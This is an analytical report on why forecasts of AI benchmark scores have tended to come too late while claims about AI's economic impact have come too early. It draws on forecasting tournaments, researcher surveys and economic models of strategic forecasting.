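# Who forecasts AI benchmarks and who forecasts AI impact: does the difference explain the errors?

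## The pattern and the explanations offered for it

Some forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) are about how well AI systems will do on tests, and others are about what the systems will change in work, products and the economy. The tests are mostly benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with an agreed method of scoring, such as mathematics questions or software faults to repair. Wider effects show up in figures such as how many firms use AI or how much they pay for it. In recent years AI systems have often reached benchmark scores sooner than forecasters expected, while wider effects have often not appeared as soon as people claimed they would. Different people tend to make the two kinds of forecast, and for different reasons, so it is not obvious whether the errors come from the forecasters or from what they are forecasting.

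The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes a clear case of forecasters expecting a benchmark result too late. In 2022 the institute ran a tournament with 169 participants. Some were superforecasters, who had been highly accurate in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. The others were domain experts, chosen for their professional knowledge of a subject. One question asked when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for secondary-school students. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% probability, and domain experts 8.6%.

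One forecast of AI's impact that proved too early came from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In March 2025 he said he thought that in three to six months we would be at the point "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code". *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs*, a post that appeared a little over seven months later, puts the AI-written share of code merged into the company's shared code nearer to 50%. The post expects the share to reach 90% between 9 and 15 months after Amodei's statement, which would make his forecast months too early.

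In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) wrote that models keep getting "more impressive at the rate the short timelines people predict", meaning people who expect human-level AI soon, but become useful only as fast as people with long timelines expect. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, quotes this line in its account of the 2025 AI Digest survey and largely agrees with it. It names one large exception, the revenue of AI companies, which grew much faster than the survey's respondents had expected.

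### Scored questions and public claims

Benchmark questions are about what score AI systems will reach on a fixed test, or when they will reach it. Impact questions are about AI's effects outside tests, such as adoption, revenue, productivity, jobs or public concern. A forecast is late if it predicted less progress or effect by a given date than occurred, or a later date than the actual one, and early if it predicted more, or an earlier date. These terms apply whether or not the outcome was welcome, so someone who predicted mass layoffs that did not happen was early.

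With probabilities the labels need some care. An event that forecasters put at 2.3% should still happen about once in 43 such cases, so the Olympiad miss proves little alone. Only a run of misses in one direction reveals a tendency to be late. (The 2022 tournament does have such a run, since its participants also expected too little on three other AI tests.)

A forecasting question can be scored only if it has resolution criteria, which are rules fixed in advance for deciding the outcome. Amodei's remark had none. A tournament question based on it might read: "By mid-September 2025, will AI have written at least 90% of the lines of code that Anthropic merged in the preceding month?" This version sets a single deadline, whereas Amodei gave a range of three months. It also specifies what to measure, which his remark left almost entirely open. "The code" could mean Anthropic's code or everybody's,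 and it could include throwaway scripts or the text that models produce during training. Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, took it to mean all code produced anywhere, while *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs* chose the charitable reading and counted only code merged at Anthropic.

Lastly, a tournament would require a probability, and Amodei stated none. The post supplies one for him, about 65% for the six-month mark, by supposing that the middle of his range was his median. A proper scoring rule can then grade the forecast. Under such a rule, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. A common example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), so lower scores are better. A forecaster who believes an event is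 70% likely, and reports 70%, expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If the same forecaster claims certainty, the expected penalty rises to 0.30. On the post's reading, Amodei's 65% would have scored 0.42, and a sceptic's 15% would have scored 0.02. But someone other than Amodei reconstructed both the measure and the probability behind that comparison, and a different reader could reconstruct them differently. Amodei's further remark, that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all code, is even harder to grade, because "may" makes it compatible with any outcome.

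### Who forecasts what

Benchmark forecasts come largely from people whose accuracy is checked. Many use platforms such as Metaculus, a website that collects probabilities from volunteers and scores them. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the human entrants in one recent Metaculus competition shared a prize of $5,000 in proportion to their points. Some platform forecasters are now AI systems, which took first, second and fifth place in that competition. The same article cites a 2015 finding by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues that superforecasters, the top group of human forecasters, could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

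Machine-learning researchers also make forecasts, mostly in surveys. In October 2023, Stein-Perlman, Salvatier and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers about the pace of AI progress and its effects. The respondents gave several milestones at least a 50% chance of being feasible by 2028. One was building a payment processing site, which is much closer to paid work than an exam is.

Public statements about impact come from a different set of people. Heads of AI companies make them in interviews and at conferences, and Fore's article gathers several about software jobs. Firms that sell AI products, and the consultancies that advise on buying them, publish projections of market size and productivity. Commentators such as Patel write essays. Economists are harder to place because they estimate effects on productivity and employment in their own research but also sit on forecasting panels. The Forecasting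 Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes one such panel, a three-year series of surveys of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* also lists industry leaders, economists and policy researchers among the panel's members.

So different groups do tend to forecast benchmarks and impact, though they overlap. Researchers have also checked some groups' forecasts more than others'. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, proposes tracking accuracy by type of forecaster. It names machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets, but not executives and vendors, who make many of the boldest claims about impact.

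### Four explanations

The two kinds of forecast may come from different people, with cautious people answering the benchmark questions and enthusiasts making the impact claims. Superforecasters earned their reputations on questions where the best guess is often that little will change, and in the 2022 tournament a simple rule that predicted no change did at least as well as the typical individual participant. Expecting little change works on most questions, but it will produce late forecasts on benchmarks that move quickly. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people who are hopeful about AI are more likely to make a career of it. In AI Impacts' collection of public predictions of human-level AI, the median researcher working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities, was around two decades more optimistic than the median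 AI researcher outside that specialism. AGI researchers also made more of these predictions than their numbers would suggest, accounting for 13 of the 41 statements since 2000. If each group stays consistently cautious or optimistic and the groups answer different questions, the averages will differ even if the questions are equally hard, which statisticians call a composition effect.

It is unclear why insiders tend to predict earlier dates. They may do so because optimists become insiders, because they underestimate how long their own projects take, or because they know more. AI Impacts' *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* compares the distributions of predicted dates that each explanation would produce and concludes that they would be too similar to tell apart.

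One explanation is that the two groups have different incentives. A tournament forecaster gains by being right. The head of an AI company gains when investors, customers and recruits believe that the technology will soon matter a great deal, and rarely suffers for being wrong. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs* makes this complaint about Amodei, saying he had an incentive first to imply that progress was fast and later to imply that his prediction had come true. On this account, the same executive might give a more sober estimate in private. But incentives explain why executives predict impact too early better than they explain why tournament forecasters predict benchmark scores too late. A proper scoring rule doesn't reward guessing low, so the forecasters' error needs another cause, such as not knowing how fast scores would rise.

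The two questions may differ enough that anyone would make these errors, because a great deal has to happen between a test score and an effect on the economy. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes this case at length. It separates invention (new AI methods) from innovation (products built on them), adoption (a person or firm decides to use a product) and diffusion (use spreads through society). Benchmarks measure only the methods. In slides on the same theme, Narayanan gives each later stage its own measure: experiments on whether a product helps its users for innovation, surveys of use for adoption, and economic indicators for diffusion.

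Different obstacles slow each stage, and one of them is poor reliability. A sepsis prediction tool from Epic, a maker of hospital software, looked accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so the tool relied on the diagnosis it was supposed to anticipate. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a newer paper, co-written by Kapoor and Narayanan, which proposes that developers measure the reliability of AI agents separately from their accuracy, because reliability lags behind. Regulation also causes delays, through medical device approval in the United States or the European Union's AI Act. Habits change slowly too. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but by the estimate in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, this came to between 0.5%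 and 3.5% of work hours. Electric power took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity figures, because factories had to change their layout before it saved them much.

Difficulty alone would make impact forecasts less accurate, but it would not make them too early. According to the essay, they are too early because people read benchmark results as if they measured usefulness. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth on the bar exam, but lawyers' daily work is different from answering exam questions, and the most important parts of it are the hardest to put in a test. Forecasting tournaments make this worse in a way. Their organisers prefer narrow, exam-like milestones because these resolve without argument.

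Patel agrees that there is a gap but rejects slow diffusion as the explanation, calling it "cope". He borrows the researcher Steven Byrnes's argument that skilled immigrants fit into an economy at once, and adds that an AI system with the same abilities would be easier to take on than a new employee, since it could read a company's files in minutes. He attributes the gap instead to models' inability to learn on the job. His example is a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a particular kind of cell. A model could be trained for that task, but training one for every small task in every laboratory would be too expensive. The two accounts give much the same explanation of past errors, that a high score was poor evidence of usefulness, but they differ about the future. If Patel is right, impact should come quickly once models can learn as people do, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor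 expect decades of adjustment even if progress in methods speeds up.

The published record may also overrepresent early predictions of human-level AI, and AI Impacts (2015) gives several reasons why. People who expect it within a decade are more worried than people who expect it in a century, so they talk about it more, and publishers prefer the alarming version. A book's subject can also affect which predictions get recorded. If ten people write books about the year 2050, and each expects human-level AI in a different decade of the century, only those who expect it before 2050 will have reason to mention it, so someone who later collects their predictions will find only early dates. Surveys should suffer less from this bias, and their median dates were in fact somewhat later than those in public statements, though AI Impacts puts the gap at less than a decade.

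That evidence is about human-level AI, so applying it to claims about jobs or revenue requires a further assumption. The Amodei case shows one way a selective record could form. He used "may" for his twelve-month forecast, but a photo caption in Fore's article has him saying that AI will be writing all code. A selective record can explain only half of the pattern, however, because tournaments keep every forecast, including the late ones.

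### One person, both kinds of question

The explanations are hard to separate as long as different people answer different questions. They come apart when one person answers both kinds.

| Explanation | Expected errors of one person who answers both kinds |
|---|---|
| Different people | The same lean on both: a cautious person is late on both, an enthusiast early on both |
| Different incentives | Errors follow the reward for each answer, with no contrast if one proper scoring rule covers both |
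| A real difference between the questions | Late on benchmark questions and early on impact questions, whatever the reward |
| A selective record | No contrast in the person's complete answers, only in those that others published or repeated |

A within-forecaster comparison, which compares the same people's errors on benchmark and impact questions, is therefore a good test of the explanation in the third row. If the contrast persists among people who answered every question under the same rules, and nobody discarded any answers, then neither a change of forecasters, nor incentives, nor selective quotation can fully explain it. If the contrast disappears, the comparison gives much less evidence about which of those other three explanations is right. Distinguishing among them would require putting identical questions to different groups, or comparing what the same people say in public and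 in private.

Even when the same person forecasts both benchmarks and impact, the difference in errors may depend on who that person is. A machine-learning researcher may know a great deal about benchmarks but very little about how firms buy software, and could predict impact too early for that reason alone. Economists' answers to the same questions would be a natural check, since economists presumably know more about firms than about benchmarks.

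## What theory says incentives do to forecasts

If incentives explain why forecasters predict AI's impact too early, then they announce earlier dates than they believe. The size of the gap depends on what a forecaster gains by naming an early year and loses by being wrong.

### Honest reporting and a reward for early dates

Suppose a forecaster has to name the year in which some AI milestone will arrive, and loses the square of the error in points. An error of one year costs 1 point and an error of three years costs 9. The forecaster is unsure of the date, and the mean of their belief is m. If they report r, their expected penalty is

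V + (r − m)²

where V is the variance of their belief, a measure of how unsure they are. Their report cannot change V, and the second term vanishes only when r equals m, so they do best by reporting what they believe. The Brier score rewards honest probabilities for the same reason, since someone who believes p and reports q expects a penalty of p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

Now suppose the forecaster also gains b points for each year by which they bring the date forward. The points might stand for interest from investors or a larger audience. Leaving out a constant, the expected penalty becomes

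V + (r − m)² + br

The slope of this expression is 2(r − m) + b, which is zero at r = m − b/2. With m = 2032 and b = 4, the best report is 2030. Reporting 2030 instead of 2032 adds 4 points to the accuracy penalty and 8 to the reward, a net gain of 4. Reporting 2029 would add 9 to the penalty and 12 to the reward, a net gain of only 3.

In a tournament with no reward for early dates, the same person would say 2032. They could therefore give one date in a tournament and another on stage without changing their mind. The gap also depends on the penalty for errors. If audiences forget most predictions, and a given error therefore loses the forecaster only half as many points, the same reward moves the announced date to 2028. Audiences could correct for the reward and the penalty if they knew them, but they seldom know either.

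### Publicity, reputation and contests

Economists have studied strategic forecasting mostly among people who predict economic growth and company earnings. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) presents a model in which all forecasters have the same information. Employers pay them partly for accuracy and partly for the publicity of getting a number exactly right. Forecasters who pick the same correct number share the publicity.

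If forecasters share the same beliefs and care only about accuracy, they all report the mean. If they care only about publicity, which is split among those who turn out to be right, they spread out until the share of forecasters at each number matches its probability. Suppose growth of 2% has a 60% chance, and growth of 1% and 3% have a 20% chance each. If 100 forecasters all said 2%, each would have a 60% chance of getting a hundredth of the publicity. One who switched to 3% would have a 20% chance of getting all of it. Forecasters keep switching until 60 of them say 2%, 20 say 1% and 20 say 3%, so they appear to disagree even though they all believe the same thing.

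Laster and colleagues tested the model on 1,197 growth forecasts from *Blue Chip Economic Indicators*, an American newsletter, for 1976 to 1995. Independent forecasters, who have the most to gain from publicity, differed from the consensus by an average of 0.82 percentage points, compared with 0.37 points for forecasters at industrial corporations, which use forecasts mainly for planning. The difference fits the model, but the type of employer explained only about a tenth of the variation in distance from the consensus.

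Concern for reputation can make forecasters more cautious, while a contest can make them exaggerate. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) analyzes both cases. To illustrate the first, suppose a forecaster's audience expects an AI milestone in 2036, but her private evidence points to 2030. She considers the two equally reliable, so her best guess is 2033. If she says 2033, an audience that assumes she is honest can work out that her evidence pointed to 2030. But she expects the milestone three years later than that, so she would seem better informed if the audience thought her evidence had pointed to 2033. She therefore forecasts mid-2034, halfway between 2033 and 2036, because an honest forecaster with evidence pointing to 2033 would do the same.

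If the audience knows that a forecaster is distorting her forecasts, it will stop trusting small differences between them, and she can then convey only roughly which way her evidence points. The distortion also weakens when there is little public information for her to stay close to. Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani tested the theory in a laboratory in *Looking into Crystal Balls* and found that people reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain, as the theory predicts. They also found two patterns that the theory does not predict.

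In a contest with a single prize, the same forecaster should move from 2033 towards 2030. A small move hardly reduces her chance of being right, but it takes her away from rivals who would share the prize. If her private evidence pointed to 2040, she would exaggerate in the other direction. A proper scoring rule does not prevent this when only the top scorer wins anything. Suppose 100 people forecast one event and all think it 10% likely. If they all report 10%, each can expect a hundredth of the prize. If one of them reports 100% instead, she wins the whole prize one time in ten, although her expected Brier penalty rises from 0.09 to 0.90. Such gambles are less attractive when there are more questions, or when the prize is divided according to points, as it was in one Metaculus competition.

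*Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) combines both motives in one model. In that model, forecasters are cautious when reputation matters more, exaggerate when the contest matters more, and report honestly only if the two motives cancel out. Using 1,318 growth forecasts from *Business Week* for 1972 to 2004, the paper estimates that forecasters gave their private information a weight of 0.27, about twice the 0.13 that honest forecasting would require.

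Competition for attention could explain that exaggeration, but so could overconfidence, as Marinovic and colleagues acknowledge. They also found that forecasts in an anonymous survey varied even more than the *Business Week* forecasts. This counts against an explanation based on publicity but does not rule it out, because forecasters often send anonymous surveys the same numbers they have prepared for public release.

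### Rewards that favour one direction

In these models, publicity and contests lead some forecasters to exaggerate upwards and others downwards, so the consensus stays roughly unbiased. For a whole group to forecast dates that are too early, the reward has to favour early dates, as b does.

Stock analysts are the best-documented case. Their employers may earn fees from the companies the analysts cover, and the analysts may need those companies' goodwill to get information. Marinovic and colleagues cite evidence that optimistic analysts had more successful careers than equally accurate colleagues. When they add a reward for optimism to their model, the bias grows with the reward and with the quality of the forecaster's private information, and shrinks as public information improves. Under this model, an AI executive who has seen unreleased systems and is talking about effects that nobody has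 measured yet could be heavily biased.

A financial interest does not always produce a visible bias. Laster and colleagues cite a study by Takatoshi Ito in which exchange-rate forecasts leaned towards outcomes that would benefit the forecaster's employer. But in their data, the type of employer explained less than 1% of the variation in how far growth forecasts were above or below the consensus. They caution that their categories did not group firms by how much they would gain from growth, so the test may have missed a bias.

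Laster and colleagues discuss an alternative to their own model, the "Rolodex hypothesis", which may be closer to how commentators on AI work. Under this hypothesis, journalists and business people who want a range of views call someone they know to be a reliable optimist or pessimist. That person benefits from an extreme position whether or not it proves correct, and so has a reason to keep it.

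*The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (Borup, Brown, Konrad and colleagues, 2006) treats claims about a technology's future as part of the effort to develop it. Such claims help to raise money and recruit allies, so they can be useful even if they are wrong. They can also affect the outcome. If a company raises money by promising a product in 2030, the money may bring the real date forward from 2032 to 2031. In the calculation above, m was fixed, but here it depends partly on what the forecaster says. A forecast may then prove nearly right partly because of the investment it attracted.

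### How honest forecasts can be late

Honest forecasts can also be late, as tournament forecasts were on several benchmarks. Suppose again that the public expects a milestone in 2036, but this time it arrives in 2030. A hundred forecasters have private evidence scattered evenly around 2030, and each honestly gives it the same weight as the public view. Averaging their forecasts cancels the errors in their private evidence but not the weight they all gave to 2036, so the average forecast is 2033, three years late. Marinovic and colleagues derive the general result that an average of honest forecasts relies too heavily on what everyone already believed.

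If the public view had been too early, the average would have been too early as well. So if the public view underestimates benchmark progress and overestimates impact, the same honest forecasters will predict benchmark results too late and impact too early, even if their incentives are the same for both.

Real tournaments show evidence of a similar error. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes a competition that American intelligence agencies sponsored from 2011 to 2013, with more than 200 questions, mostly on geopolitics and economics. Forecasters sometimes reacted too much to news, but reacting too little was the bigger problem. They showed hardly any overconfidence, about as little as weather forecasters. Tetlock and colleagues suspect that people in polarised debates would also make more careful claims if they joined tournaments. Their results cannot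 settle this, because the volunteers who took part may have been more careful than public commentators to begin with.

### Prominent experts and the press

The best-known evidence on whether prominent experts forecast well comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts on subjects such as the stability of states, the growth of emerging markets and the risk of war. The experts gave probabilities, which he could compare with what happened. He promised them anonymity to get their cooperation, and they had no public contest to win.

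Experts whom the media sought out were more overconfident than those with less exposure. CNN Money's *Ditch the 'Experts'* (2006) describes fame as the one consistent difference Tetlock found between better and worse forecasters. Education, experience and access to classified information made almost no difference. Thinking style seems to be part of the reason. Experts who tended to weigh arguments on both sides were less overconfident and less prominent, though the correlations were modest (0.37 and 0.28). Tetlock thinks the influence runs both ways, since the media may prefer overconfident experts and those experts may also seek out the media.

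Tetlock's experts were anonymous, so they had nothing to gain by exaggerating to him, but the prominent ones were still overconfident. They seem to have believed what they said, or at least to have kept up the habit of exaggerating in private. This is some evidence against the idea that famous forecasters hold sober views and exaggerate only in public, and it suggests that the media choose people who are already overconfident.

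Dramatic predictions did badly whether they were hopeful or gloomy. In his column *How accurate are your pet pundits*, Tetlock reports that optimists gave probabilities of 65% to good outcomes that happened 15% of the time, and pessimists gave 70% to bad outcomes that happened 12% of the time. If every forecast had used those probabilities, the optimists' Brier score would have been 0.38 and the pessimists' 0.44, both worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50% every time. In this report's terms, both groups were early, because they expected more change than occurred.

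The economist Bryan Caplan objects in *Tackling Tetlock* that Tetlock made experts look worse than they are by deliberately choosing difficult and controversial questions. This is a good reason not to conclude that experts know little in general, but it is less of a problem for the comparison between prominent and obscure experts, since both faced hard questions. The difference between the two groups may not hold in every field. In 2011, CXO Advisory, an investment research site, found almost no correlation (−0.05) between the accuracy of 60 stock-market commentators and their number of Google results.

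Selective quotation alone could make published forecasts too early, even if forecasters are unbiased on average. Suppose 100 people predict when AI will have some economic effect, and their errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 years. If a newspaper quotes the ten earliest predictions, they will be about 8.8 years too early on average, because the lowest tenth of a normal distribution lies on average about 1.755 standard deviations below the mean. If it quotes the earliest half, they will still be about 4 years too early on average.

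Nobody in this example has exaggerated, and the average of all 100 forecasts is correct. If all 100 forecasters had also moved their dates two years earlier to please an audience, the ten in the newspaper would be 10.8 years early, and readers could not tell how much of the error came from the forecasters and how much from the editor. One way to find out would be to ask the same ten people an unrelated question. If they were early only by chance, they should show no bias the second time, whereas enthusiasts would probably be early again.

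### Motives that work the other way

Some researchers have motives of their own, and some of those motives favour early dates. A researcher who fears being accused of hype by colleagues has a negative b. If b is −2, a belief in 2032 becomes a forecast of 2033. A researcher who wants governments to prepare for dangerous AI may prefer to name an early date, and can do so without trying to mislead anyone. *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* offers a simpler explanation of biased forecasts than strategic behaviour, which is that errors in one direction do more harm than errors in the other. If each year of preparing too late does three times as much harm as each year of preparing too early, the best single date to prepare for is the one with only a 25% chance that the event will come sooner. Anyone who reads that date as the researcher's median will think the forecast was too early.

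Warnings are also easier to excuse when they prove wrong. In WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, Tetlock describes how a forecaster who wrongly predicted that a country had weapons of mass destruction could call the error the right mistake to make. Forecasters also commonly say that the event will still happen, but later, a defence that is especially useful to anyone who predicted a date.

Sellers of AI sometimes have good reason to forecast cautiously. Nobody will audit an executive's claim about jobs in five years' time, but investors will soon be able to check next year's revenue target against audited accounts. An executive who expects them to punish a shortfall may prefer a target that the company can beat. The same person could therefore predict AI's effect on employment too early and their own company's sales too low. If incentives cause the errors, impact forecasts should be less biased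 towards early dates when someone will check them soon and strictly.

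## Scored forecasts of benchmarks by tournament forecasters and researchers

Organisers of tournaments on AI benchmarks pay forecasters for accuracy, and the outcomes are known within a few years. If the forecasts predict dates that are too late, it is most likely because the forecasters really expected less progress.

### The Hypermind contest

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores that AI systems would reach on four benchmarks by the end of June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The forecasters used Hypermind, a platform that typically pays people under a proper scoring rule. Anyone could sign up, so they were probably a more mixed group than the superforecasters in other tournaments, though the newsletter Planned Obsolescence calls them superforecasters. Between 60 and 70 people took part and shared $5,000 per benchmark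 across all four years, an average of about $80 each per benchmark, or $20 per question.

Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, calls MATH and MMLU the most notable of the four benchmarks. MATH consists of problems from secondary-school mathematics contests that require working out an answer rather than choosing one. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exams in many subjects, from secondary-school to postgraduate level. One of the other two benchmarks measured how well systems recognise actions in short videos, and the other measured how well they classify small images altered to fool them (adversarial CIFAR-10).

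| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual best score | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | Late |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | Late |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% | Slightly late |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | Slightly early |

The scores on MATH and MMLU both fell outside the range that the forecasters had considered 90% likely. But the MATH miss depended heavily on a coincidence. Google published Minerva, a language model trained on extra technical writing, on 30 June 2022, the day the question closed. Until then the best score had been about 7%, so if the question had closed a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been a little too high. Benchmark scores can rise in jumps, so the closing date can affect both the size and the direction of an error. The MMLU miss is more reliable evidence, because the record of 67.5% was already three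 months old.

Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had done a poor job. The pay was low, and Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty they could express on some questions. He had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting record and an interest in AI, about $2,500 to forecast the MATH score in 2026. Neither problem affected their forecast, but they still gave only about a 25% chance that the score would be above 50.3% by then. AI systems reached that level in 2022.

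The forecasters also had public reasons to expect little progress. The researchers who introduced MATH in early 2021 wrote that accuracy was rising very slowly as models grew, and that substantial progress would need better algorithms. Forecasters who gave that view some weight would all have erred in the same direction, like the honest forecasters in the earlier example who share a mistaken public view.

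Steinhardt had expected even less progress than the Hypermind forecasters, whose prediction of a 52% MATH score by 2025 seemed surprisingly high to him at the time. He thought most machine-learning researchers expected slower progress than he did, but this was only his impression, since none of them had registered forecasts.

In July 2022, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023. *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022) describes how he and his research group spent an hour working them out. The MATH record had risen from 6.9% to 50.3% in about 15 months, or 2.9 percentage points a month. Another year at that pace would have taken it to 85%. Gains on a new benchmark usually slow down after an early jump, so the group assumed progress would continue at 60% of the earlier pace, which gave 71%. They checked this against a list of easy improvements to Minerva. Steinhardt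 then moved his median to 73%, partly because Metaculus users were forecasting 74%. The result was 69.6%, so this time both forecasts were slightly too high.

On MMLU, Steinhardt's median was 82%, close to the Metaculus forecast, and the result was 86.4%. Hypermind forecasters did much worse. Their median when he wrote was 72.5%, which was low even for models that already existed. DeepMind's Chinchilla held the record of 67.5%, but Minerva did 20.1 percentage points better on science and mathematics, which made up 19 of the 57 subjects. A model that matched Minerva on those 19 and Chinchilla on the other subjects would gain 6.7 points (20.1 × 19/57) and reach 74.2%. Hypermind forecasters had until mid-August to revise their answers, a month longer than Steinhardt allowed himself, and the result was still far outside their range.

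### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Unlike the Hypermind contest, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) separated specialists from generalists. Its participants answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics between June and October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process that rewarded people both for accurate forecasts and for arguments that made other participants' forecasts more accurate.

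By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Three were about scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY (a test of how well a system understands long texts), and a fourth was the question about the Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probability that each group gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
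| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold standard at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Domain experts gave the outcomes two and a half times as much probability on average, but they too thought each one unlikely. How bad these forecasts look depends on how closely the four outcomes were connected. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. If the four could only happen together, the chance would be that of the least likely one, about 1 in 43 for superforecasters and 1 in 12 for experts. Progress in language models contributed to all four, so the truth is somewhere in between, and probably closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

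Despite the experts' advantage on AI, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions in the tournament. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily have been chance. (A comparison group of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.) Many of the questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and superforecasters may have done well enough on those to make up for their lower accuracy on AI.

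Individual participants also failed to beat a rule of extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which may have been enough to beat the rule of predicting no change, but not the trend rule. Neither rule would have been much use on MATH. Just before Minerva appeared, both would have given a score near 7%. Just after, the trend rule would have given 85% for the following June, about 15 points too high.

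Discussion in the tournament did not always help. Planned Obsolescence describes another XPT question, about the cost of the most expensive AI training run in 2030. Superforecasters and experts predicted roughly $100 million to $180 million, while the newsletter predicted that the cost would pass $1 billion by 2025. A reader who checked the full tournament report noted in the comments that the experts had begun with much higher estimates and lowered them after talking to the superforecasters. The two groups' final forecasts are therefore not independent, and the experts' forecasts on some questions might have been less late if they had answered alone.

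### Green hydrogen and carbon capture

On climate technology, the XPT participants made the opposite error and expected too much progress. The median superforecaster expected green hydrogen, which is made with renewable electricity, to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

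In the same tournament and under the same rules, superforecasters expected progress in AI later than it came and progress in climate technology sooner than it came. If general caution about technology had made them late on AI, they should have been late on hydrogen too. Domain experts expected more technological progress than superforecasters on all six questions, so their forecasts were closer on AI but further off on climate. Experts on AI and on climate are mostly different people, so this may be because specialists tend to expect a lot from their own field, which would fit AI Impacts' argument about selection.

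Whether the climate result applies to AI's impact depends on why the participants predicted progress too early. A benchmark question resolves on the best score that anyone reports, so only one laboratory has to succeed once. For green hydrogen to become cheap or carbon capture to reach a large scale, many firms must raise money, build plants and find customers, and a delay at any stage holds back the result. AI's effects on productivity and employment also depend on decisions by many firms. If forecasters tend to overlook such delays, they should predict those effects too early as well.

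But AI software does not need a new plant for every customer, and many people began using it within two years of its release. AI companies' revenue grew faster than respondents to the 2025 AI Digest survey expected. Two questions about heavy industry are weak evidence about a technology that can spread this way, and they are probably a better guide to robots or data centres than to chatbots. The XPT has more relevant questions, including ones on the share of adults in rich countries who are working or looking for work, and the share of American output that comes from software and information services. These resolve in 2030.

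### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The respondents had recently published at leading conferences or in a leading journal. They answered anonymously, so they could not gain publicity from their answers. In 2023 AI Impacts offered $50 for taking part but no reward for being right, which gave people little reason to spend long on an answer.

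The surveys cover many tasks that are less like exams than MATH or MMLU. According to Planned Obsolescence, the 2016 respondents were reasonably accurate overall, but progress was slower than they expected in games and robotics and faster in language, including programming. The 2022 respondents did worse. They thought AI was years away from writing a secondary-school history essay, or from answering open-ended factual questions better than an expert with a search engine, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 reached such milestones within months.

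These forecasts are hard to score fairly because respondents were predicting when a task would become feasible. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) explains that a task was feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. If a system performs a task before the predicted date, the forecast was clearly late. If the date passes and no system has performed the task, the forecast may have been early, or the laboratories may have been working on something else. Late forecasts are therefore easier to identify than early ones, and some of the apparent delays in games and robotics may reflect the laboratories' lack of interest.

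Grace and colleagues found that, of the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, 21 had earlier forecast dates in 2023 and 11 had later ones. The average change was only one year, even though GPT-4 came out between the surveys. In 2023, respondents collectively still gave AI a 50% chance of proving theorems worthy of top mathematics journals within 22 years, and of solving famous open problems in mathematics within 27. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a much easier test than research, less than two years after that survey.

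### Every task and every occupation

AI Impacts also asked two questions about when machines would outperform people at everything. One was about "high-level machine intelligence", when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other was about "full automation of labor", when the same is true of every occupation. For both, AI Impacts told respondents to consider whether automation would be feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it.

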